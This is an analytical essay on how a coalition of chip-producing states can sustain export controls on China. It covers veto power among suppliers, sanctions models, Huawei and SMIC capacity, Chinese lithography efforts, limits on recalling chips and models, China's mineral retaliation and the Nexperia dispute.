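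When every tool is indispensable, the buyer needs all three states to sell, so each can veto supply and C gains nothing by selling alone. Suppose C gives up $1 billion a year in profit for an embargo it values at only $0.4 billion, a net loss of $0.6 billion. If the tools were interchangeable, C could end the embargo by selling. But when they are indispensable, A's refusal is enough to keep the factory closed, and C loses its profit even if it is willing to sell.

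That veto makes it easier to deny the buyer chips but harder to reward it. Under a conditional access agreement, a buyer could meet every safety condition and still get nothing because C was holding out for money or a concession in an unrelated dispute. The same would apply to a deal offering China tools in return for limits on AI training.

Members may also prefer that another member use the veto, because one refusal is enough and the state that refuses is the obvious target for retaliation. The Netherlands could keep EUV machines out of China by itself, but Rogowsky, a former chief economist of the US International Trade Commission, reports that Dutch officials grew anxious that theirs was the only EU country openly acting against China and pressed for a Europe-wide approach.

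### How much of the chip industry fits each example

Real supply chains contain both kinds of product. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, measures how concentrated each step is by summing the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A step with a single supplier scores 10,000, and one with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000. Cloud computing scores about 1,410, memory 4,174, packaging 8,100 and lithography 10,000. The lithography score fits EUV machines better than DUV machines, for which ASML has competitors.

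The index is calculated from company market shares, although a coalition would be made up of governments. Counterpoint Research's figures for the three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) give an index of about 3,900. Counting the two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, as one supplier raises it to about 7,200. The two compete fiercely, but a single licensing decision in Seoul could bind them both, so an HBM coalition needs to hold only two governments together.

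Etching and deposition are closer to the first example, because American and Japanese companies compete directly and Chinese machines are improving. Even where a tool has no substitute, a lone seller would earn more than the second example suggests, because many tools are also useful for making older chips and a buyer that hopes the embargo will end can store machines.

### What research on sanctions adds

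Formal research supports the idea that outsiders can profit from other states' restraint. *Multiplayer boycotts in convex games* (Fokkink and de Munnik, 2023) studies boycotts in games where a player adds more to a group the larger the group already is. It finds that a player boycotted by many others suffers most, and that those who take no part may benefit.

States outside the coalition may also choose a side. *Bystander on the Fence* (Morgan and Xia, 2026) models a sanctioning coalition, a target and a bystander large enough to affect prices. The coalition and the target both bid for the bystander, which joins one of them only if the offer leaves it at least as well off as acting alone. Morgan and Xia fitted the model to trade in Russian crude oil, treating India and China together as the bystander. The model matched actual trade best when the bystander cooperated with Russia, in which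 case sanctions reduced Russia's welfare by 0.87%. The reduction could have reached 1.45% if all three had acted separately and 2.15% if the bystander had helped the coalition. Morgan and Xia conclude that the sanctions could have been roughly 70% more effective if India and China had acted independently or the coalition had made them a better offer.

In the model, a coalition that cannot compensate the bystander efficiently also has to bear most of the burden itself. When almost all the money paid to the bystander is wasted, reducing Russia's welfare by 1.3% requires a tariff of about 150% from the coalition and about 20% from the bystander. If the payments reach the bystander in full, a tariff of about 40% from each achieves the same reduction.

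However, a promise of compensation has to be believable. In the model, no party can credibly promise so much that it would be better off acting alone. A strong coalition may therefore have trouble buying a partner's support, because the partner knows how well the coalition could do without it. This is a problem for the United States, which can apply its own law to much of the chip trade and so has less need to keep a promise to an ally.

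One of the model's conclusions applies poorly to chips. Morgan and Xia find that the coalition sometimes does best by bidding up the price and letting the target win, because paying the bystander also hurts the target. Overpaying for the right to sell oil leaves Russia poorer, and overpaying for lithography machines would do the same to China, but China would still get the machines the coalition wanted to withhold.

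*A Model of the Chip War* (Kyungtae Park, 2021) examines how an export ban can create new competitors. The model is based on Japan's 2019 restrictions on chemicals for South Korean chipmakers. One supplier dominates the market, but less advanced companies could enter if a customer helped pay for better technology. When the supplier's government bans sales, the customer makes that investment. It then has little reason to return after the ban ends, so a temporary restriction can permanently weaken the supplier.

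To prevent this, the government has to stop every company that could enter the market, including companies in other countries. Park lists the drawbacks as lost trade, side payments to states that give up profits, and political tension. He also argues that a restriction needs more cooperation when the supply chain is divided among more companies and countries. But newcomers in his model can enter only if their technology is already good enough to be worth improving. Some chemical suppliers met that condition in 2019, whereas no company other than ASML was close to selling an EUV machine.

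### Controls that are too strict

Yoon, Oh and colleagues' *Export Controls and Strategic Adaptation in Global Supply Chains* (2026) uses a game-theoretic model to examine how strict controls should be. According to Ansari's summary, very strict controls can backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country, while very lenient ones allow persistent evasion. Controls work best when governments adjust enforcement to the other side's response and keep compliance costs manageable for their own companies.

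*The economics of compute export controls*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the larger the price gap created by a tariff or other trade barrier, the more people can earn by evading it. A stricter export control therefore needs better enforcement just to stay as effective as before, and a coalition that relies on its weakest licensing office may not be able to provide it.

Some evidence supports the effect on innovation. Liu, Liu and colleagues studied companies that could supply the goods restricted by export controls on China, and found that their patent applications for those products more than quadrupled. Applications show where companies directed their research, but many never lead to a product that a factory would buy. China was also subsidising its chip industry, which may explain part of the increase.

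Members of a coalition also disagree about how strict controls should be. A rule that helps Chinese firms catch up in etching threatens Tokyo Electron and its American competitors far more than ASML. Each government will tend to favour strict controls on products where its own companies have least to fear from new competitors, so a common rule may be too strict for one member and too lenient for another, even if all agree about the danger from China.

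### Persuasion, compensation and compulsion

Persuasion tries to raise S, the value a government places on the common policy. It is the best method where one state controls an indispensable product, because only that state has to be convinced. It requires few resources, and a government that acts on its own judgement has reason to keep the policy when Washington turns to other issues. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025), which is otherwise very critical of American controls, credits the Biden administration with aligning Japan and the Netherlands on advanced chipmaking tools.

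A state is more persuasive when it accepts losses of its own. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, described the unilateral controls of October 2022 as a way to "show that we had skin in the game", according to The Diplomat (2023). Lam Research expected the controls to reduce its 2023 revenue by roughly $2.5 billion. Conversely, Sojun Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the Trump administration's internal dispute over selling Nvidia's H20 to China created doubt about American intentions and made allied cooperation harder to sustain.

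Rogowsky proposes a standing "Tech Control Alliance" to make persuasion more systematic. Its members would share licensing data, keep common lists and approach other countries together. Sharing data would also shorten the time a member could sell in secret, which matters most where products are interchangeable.

Compensation raises T. It suits governments that share the aim but have far more to lose than their partners, as South Korea does in memory chips. Sojun Park argues that an allied regime will last only if the United States acknowledges and offsets the uneven costs of its controls. He is right that persuasion cannot solve this problem, because a government may be fully convinced of the danger and still be unable to justify a loss that its partners do not share.

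The payment could also take the form of market access or joint protection against retaliation. ITIF's *South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production* (2025) expects better access to allied markets to gradually make up for lost exports to China. CFR's *Strengthening Strategic Technology Cooperation Between South Korea and United States* recommends that the two countries plan a joint response to Chinese retaliation, and notes that Chip 4 members never came to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Such insurance could be cheaper than a subsidy because members would pay only if China retaliated.

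The planned American contribution to the Pax Silica fund is $250 million for all members and purposes, far less than the roughly €9.5 billion of ASML's 2025 sales that came from China. ASML could sell many of those machines to other customers, so its loss would be smaller than the sales figure, but the gap would still be very large. Market access and relief from licensing could be worth more than the fund, though Washington can withdraw them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule left the underlying legal authority intact, so a later administration could restore similar limits.

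Compulsion reduces G by attaching a penalty to selling. In the example with interchangeable tools, a penalty of $1.4 billion would keep C in the group just as a payment of $1.4 billion would. A penalty is also cheaper if the threat succeeds, because it never has to be imposed, whereas compensation must be paid every year. The case for compulsion is strongest when one holdout among competing suppliers could take all the others' sales and neither argument nor money has persuaded it. A rule that binds all the competitors also assures each company that its rivals will not profit from its restraint.

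But C would be less content if it valued the embargo at only $0.4 billion. A large enough penalty could still keep it in, but it would be worse off than under unrestricted trade and would look for a way out. For a toolmaker, that means replacing the American parts and software that bring its products under US law. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom, finds that extraterritorial American controls caused political crises in US alliances, even though conditions for cooperation were far better than they are now. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* uses the political scientist James Morrow's theory of unequal alliances to argue that a dominant member can keep its partners in line through rewards and punishments, but if it becomes too dominant, it can trap them in policies that harm their own interests.

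Governments often combine these methods. In October 2025, according to Rogowsky, Malaysia and Cambodia signed trade agreements in which they promised to align with all American export controls in force and to stop their companies from backfilling. Because the agreements also covered tariffs, it is hard to say how much Washington rewarded the two countries and how much it pressured them. Their companies sell few advanced tools today, so they give up little by making this promise. They would give up more, and the promise would be harder to obtain, if they developed a toolmaking industry with Chinese customers.

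## How far control over chip production reaches

Refusing to sell works only while the buyer has no other source. In 2026 China made about a twentieth as much AI computing power as Nvidia sold, and its factories still depended on foreign lithography machines and memory. That dependence will probably last until at least 2030. But a coalition that controls production cannot control chips it has already sold or trained models, and China controls materials that the coalition's members need.

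### Chinese AI chips and memory

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, which accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power China produces, will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will sell 5.9 million much faster chips. In H100 equivalents, Huawei's output is about 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei makes just under 4% as much, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

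One earlier forecast was that Huawei's output would fall to about 300,000 chips in 2026 for lack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei avoided this by using up old stocks and designing a chip that doesn't need HBM.

| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably made in China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
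| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The 950PR is for the stage when an AI model reads a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but relatively little memory traffic. Only about a sixth of the year's chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative.

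China's memory makers are expanding quickly. CXMT, the largest, was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and analysts expect 100,000 by the end of 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese producers can supply to Huawei, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from 2.7 times to about 9. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia's lead in total computing power over Huawei chips that use Chinese HBM, which shrinks only from about 200-fold to 100-fold. By then HBM controls will matter less and controls on processor fabrication will matter more.

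SMIC, which fabricates Huawei's processors, fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does. It also wastes more chips. According to Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, the think tank CNAS estimated that 26% of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips worked, compared with 90% at TSMC. Large chips suffer most. If defects are scattered evenly over a wafer, the share of working chips is

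Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the chip's area. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of phone processors measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect rate, only about 12% of 800-square-millimetre processors would. This is probably why Huawei cut the size of its processor dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to 400 in the 950. In the example, that change would raise the share that work from about 18% to 35%.

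Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its newest system connects up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. American and Japanese controls on supercomputers in the 1980s failed because engineers linked ordinary processors in the same way. But many firms sold those processors, whereas Huawei has to get its chips from SMIC and compete for scarce memory. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September 2026 that the company could not meet demand even within China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

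TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, half of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek intends to use them to run models, not to train them. It previously tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete the run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

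Satellite images also provide evidence of the shortage. Epoch AI used images of cooling equipment to estimate the power of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its capacity at 81,000 H100 equivalents and its power at 170 megawatts. That is 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026). Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power of about 946 megawatts, so the American site gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* concludes that China's data centres are short of chips, not electricity. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, by which time Colossus 2 will have grown too.

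Chinese developers have far more computing power than Huawei alone can supply. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP) of 4.6 million H100 equivalents, rising to 8.8 million in 2027. The estimate includes imported, smuggled and rented chips. About 65% of the 2027 total would come from American designs, so the producing states still have a great deal to withhold. Capacity rented abroad would account for 2.8 million of the 8.8 million, and the US rule of November 2026 on remote access could reduce that considerably.

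### Lithography and ways around it

The EUV machine is the hardest of these products to replace. Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, cites a Reuters report that a team including former ASML engineers finished a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025, using parts from older ASML machines. The prototype produces EUV light but had not made a working chip at the time of the report. The government is aiming for 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. One obstacle is the mirrors, which ASML buys from Zeiss and which take months to make and align.

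*Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, a Huawei executive, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date. A first working chip would still be a long way from mass production. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and customers sold the first chips made with the technology in 2019. China should need less time because it knows the method works and has hired people with experience in it, but Epoch AI does not expect Chinese machines to be in use until after 2030.

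China has made more progress with DUV. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reports that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna has begun production and plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares those five with ASML's 130 a year. The Chinese machines still need testing and perform much worse than ASML's. If all 25 worked, they would add only about 7% to the 343 immersion machines that Chinese-owned factories have imported from ASML. For now, they are mainly a backup in case servicing of the imported machines is banned.

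Huawei also has a plan that relies less on better lithography. Its technique, LogicFolding, stacks two layers of circuits, each printed on older machines, and joins them with thousands of tiny copper connections. Huawei first used it in a phone processor in 2026 and aims to use it in an Ascend chip in 2030. By 2031 it hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre chip, though Epoch AI expects the result to use more power and cost more. Yield is again a problem, because both layers have to work. At a yield of 70% per layer, about half of the stacks would work, but at 12% only about 1 in 70 would.

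The machines that bond the layers are mostly outside export controls. Epoch AI names EV Group of Austria and Besi of the Netherlands as leading suppliers. Chinese customers provided 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. The next useful chokepoint may therefore be a tool that no government now restricts. One of its main suppliers is in Austria, which had no part in the 2023 understanding on chipmaking tools, so a coalition with fixed members and a fixed list of controlled tools would miss it.

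### What producing states cannot take back

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines 15 developments that could stop governments from restraining AI if they later wanted to. Peter Barnett works at MIRI, which advocates such restraint, and he has in mind a treaty that would track chips and limit training. In his own judgement, four of the developments are reversible, six are difficult to reverse and five are almost impossible to reverse. The last column of the table below applies some of these ratings to a coalition of chip producers.

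| Development | Barnett's rating | What producing states could do |
|---|---|---|
| States refuse inspection | Reversible | Offer chips in return for access |
| Governments cannot track new chip production | Difficult | Keep factories few, and monitor them |
| Governments cannot track existing chips | Difficult | Little, unless the chips are on their territory |
| Developers train large models across many small sites | Difficult | Limit sales to small buyers |
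| Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed | Almost impossible | Very little |
| Someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible | Withhold chips beforehand |

Barnett considers it much easier to track new chips than those already sold. Governments can block a new shipment by refusing a licence, but to find chips that have already been exported they need police, inspectors and the cooperation of the receiving country. Most AI computing power is in a small number of large data centres, which makes tracking easier, although even a small untracked share could be enough for a large training run. Barnett is more pessimistic in his text than in his table, warning that widespread proliferation of AI hardware might be "effectively irreversible".

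He therefore suggests that small buyers rent chips instead of owning them, which would keep the hardware where governments can find it. The November 2026 rule on remote access discourages large Chinese customers from renting. The rule should reduce China's computing power, but some of those customers may turn to smuggled or Chinese-made chips that outsiders cannot monitor. A coalition will sometimes have to choose between denying China computing power and keeping track of it.

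Trained models are even harder to recover. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run a copy. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training leaves many copies on different machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that all of them are gone. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a state that gives it up no longer has it. Controls modeled on nuclear agreements therefore work for chip production but not for models that have already been copied.

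Developers can also learn from a model without having its weights by training a new model on its answers, which is called distillation. ServerNews reports IFP's estimate that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. IFP considers distillation one of the main reasons the gap is so small. Export controls on chips cannot prevent distillation, though American companies can try to detect and block it.

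The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling as well. Barnett cites estimates of between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. If the need falls by a factor of r each year, a developer with 1/k of the computing power has to wait

t = ln k / ln r years

before it can train a model that the leader can train today. Applied to the 25-fold gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's output, this gives just under three years at the slow rate and about nine months at the fast one. American developers benefit from new methods too, so they can stay ahead. That satisfies a government that wants a lead over China, but not one that wants to keep a particular dangerous ability out of everyone's hands. For that purpose, the same controls on production become weaker every year.

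Safety features built into chips may arrive too late to help. Ansari warns that developing and widely deploying on-chip metering would take about as long as the concentration of chipmaking is likely to last. The estimates he cites for this work add up to five and a half to eight years. If work had begun in 2026, most chips would not have the feature until between 2031 and 2034. By then China may be making advanced chips without it.

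### Dependence on Taiwan and on single firms

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, which China claims and which often has earthquakes. A blockade or a war would stop deliveries to the coalition's own members, while SMIC's factories would probably keep running for some time. If the interruption cut Nvidia's output by 96%, Nvidia would produce about as much new computing power as Huawei. The United States would still have far more chips in use than China, but its lead would stop growing.

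New factories elsewhere reduce this risk. TSMC began producing 4-nanometre chips in Arizona in late 2024, and in March 2025 it raised its planned investment there to $165 billion. Rapidus, a company backed by the Japanese government, aims to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido from 2027. TSMC's first factory in Japan and the one it is building in Dresden are for older generations of chips, used mainly in cars and industrial equipment, so they add little to the supply of AI chips.

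Only a small share of advanced wafer production has to be outside Taiwan to protect the supply of wafers for AI chips. These chips use so few of the world's advanced processor wafers that plants outside Taiwan with about an eighth of world capacity could in principle have met the four largest designers' needs in 2025. Taiwan's packaging is harder to replace. In 2025, wafers made in Arizona for Nvidia's Blackwell chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Until other countries can package these chips on a large scale, a factory in Arizona offers only partial protection.

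New factories also change who has power within the coalition. An exporter needs no Taiwanese licence to ship a chip made and packaged in Arizona, and US law covers the chip without the foreign direct product rule. Once such a factory can replace a Taiwanese one, Taiwan can no longer block supply on its own. Its allies also have less reason to defend it, which helps explain why Taiwan's government has tried to keep the newest manufacturing technology at home. South Korea or Japan would also gain influence if Samsung or Rapidus won a large share of AI chip production.

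Barnett wants governments to keep the supply chain concentrated so that inspectors have fewer factories to watch. Some production could still move to safer places. At a minimum, he wants chipmaking tools to go only to countries likely to accept inspection under a future agreement. A few additional plants in the United States and Japan would meet that condition and make supply safer, while adding only modestly to the work of monitoring.

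Concentration also gives a few companies great influence. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. TSMC failed to identify Huawei as the real customer, and so supplied the processors for a large share of Huawei's later output. Nvidia uses about half of the world's HBM, so its purchasing decisions affect how many chips its competitors can make.

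Companies of this size also have political influence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, prominently opposes strict chip controls. President Trump helped him regain his position on 23 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). CoCom's members could play one computer maker off against another, but governments that want the best AI chips have few alternatives to Nvidia and almost none to TSMC.

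### Chinese controls on minerals

China has chokepoints of its own. It produced 99% of the world's primary gallium in 2025, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony. According to International Energy Agency data cited by The Standard, China is the largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%. The government has used this position repeatedly since 2023.

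| Date | Chinese measure |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | Export restrictions on gallium and germanium take effect |
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, in response to new US chip controls |
| April 2025 | Controls on seven rare earths, after new US tariffs |
| October 2025 | Much broader rare earth controls |
| November 2025 | One-year pause of the American ban and the October controls, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping |
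| 9 November 2026 | Pause of the October 2025 controls extended to 10 January 2027 |
| 24 November 2026 | Pause of the ban on exports to the United States extended to 27 January 2027 |

The first restrictions sharply raised the price of gallium and sent buyers looking for other suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025). China keeps its control during the pauses. Exporters still need licences, and VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes the China specialist Bonnie Glaser as saying that exports to American military users remain prohibited.

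These materials matter more to the wider economy than to AI processors, which are made of silicon. Gallium goes mainly into power electronics and radio equipment, and germanium into optical fibre and infrared lenses. A ban would therefore disrupt weapons, telecommunications and some data centre equipment before it stopped TSMC from making processors. But the threat has affected chip policy. In 2025 the United States dropped its licence requirement for chip design software in return for rare earth magnets.

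China's latest extensions are short, so the mineral ban remains a threat. The Chinese commerce ministry said the American rule on remote access broke understandings between the two presidents, and it warned of countermeasures. Soon afterwards it still extended the pause on the mineral ban, but only by two months. The wider trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

China's control of minerals may not last as long as ASML's control of EUV. Other countries know how to refine gallium and stopped largely because Chinese producers were cheaper. Governments can pay for new plants, though Tom's Hardware judged in late 2025 that these plants were years from producing meaningful amounts. Until then, each side can hurt the other, which was hardly true of CoCom and the Soviet Union.

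### The Nexperia dispute

The case of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, showed in 2025 how such retaliation can spread. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes some of the world's simplest chips, which carmakers buy in huge numbers. On 30 September the Dutch government took control of the company's main decisions on national security grounds. A court in Amsterdam suspended its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, over claims of mismanagement.

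China responded in October by blocking exports from Nexperia's packaging factory in Dongguan. About 70% of the company's shipments had come from the factory, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Honda had to stop making some cars, and Mercedes-Benz searched for other suppliers. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that Beijing lifted the ban after Trump met Xi in late October. In November the Dutch government gave up its control of the company as a "show of goodwill".

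Nexperia remained split. Its wafers came mainly from Germany and Britain, while much of its packaging was done in China. The Dutch head office stopped sending wafers to Dongguan and accused the Chinese units of refusing to pay. The Chinese units stopped following its instructions. Wingtech's revenue fell by 94% in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). But the Chinese units turned to local wafer makers and had largely rebuilt their supply chain by September 2026.

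The lawsuits over Nexperia continue. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026) reports that a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's shares in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029. Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026) reports that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and others, whom it accuses of building a rival supply chain. In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the order has no force in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

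Nexperia's chips are so simple that a new supplier could take over within about a year, whereas nobody could replace the supplier of EUV machines that quickly. Even so, a short interruption stopped car factories on other continents. China's export ban was retaliation for a Dutch decision, but it hurt companies in Japan and Germany, and a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents ended it. A small member of a chip coalition may therefore have to rely on the United States to settle a dispute with China, and the United States may want something in return.

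### Whether controls speed up substitution

Critics argue that export controls push China to build the industry the controls are meant to hold back, and there is good evidence for this. Companies that could replace restricted goods have filed many more patents, and Chinese toolmakers have gained market share. Heffernan cites a Reuters report that regulators have told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. In May 2026 Huang said Nvidia had "really largely conceded" the Chinese market. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, by Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train new ones.

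Controls also give Huawei customers who have to make its chips work, and money cannot easily buy such customers. Nvidia's software improved partly because leading developers used it heavily and reported its faults. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could now do the same for Huawei, but they still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

Supporters of controls reply that Huawei remains far behind despite this effort. Epoch AI estimates that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of what Nvidia may make in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations goes further, arguing that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. That is too strong if Epoch AI's figures are right, since a thirteenfold increase, which Huawei is also unlikely to achieve, would raise its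 2026 output to half of Nvidia's for that year.

Controls can speed up substitution and still delay the date at which China catches up. Suppose that without them China would make a quarter as much computing power as Nvidia, and that this ratio would grow by 25% a year. China would catch up in a little over six years. Now suppose that controls reduce the starting ratio to 4%. To catch up by the same date, China would have to raise the ratio by about 68% a year. If controls doubled the growth rate to 50%, China would still catch up almost two years later than without them.

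Nobody knows what the figures would have been without controls. China was already trying to build its own chip industry in the 1990s, and it would have subsidised one in the 2020s anyway. The effect of controls also differs by product. Chinese companies were already fairly close in etching and deposition machines, so closing the market to foreign suppliers probably helped them catch up. In EUV lithography, extra money and urgency have produced a prototype, but Chinese factories have had to do without the machines since 2019. South Korean memory makers caught up with Japan in about a decade, but they could buy the best foreign tools.

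The offer of H200 chips in 2026 is the best available test of whether relaxing controls would slow China's replacement of foreign chips with its own. Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H200s, so lifting the controls now would probably not persuade it to stop building its own industry. Lifting them could still shorten the delay they cause in China's AI development. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. China could use those chips to train better models while it continued to replace foreign suppliers.
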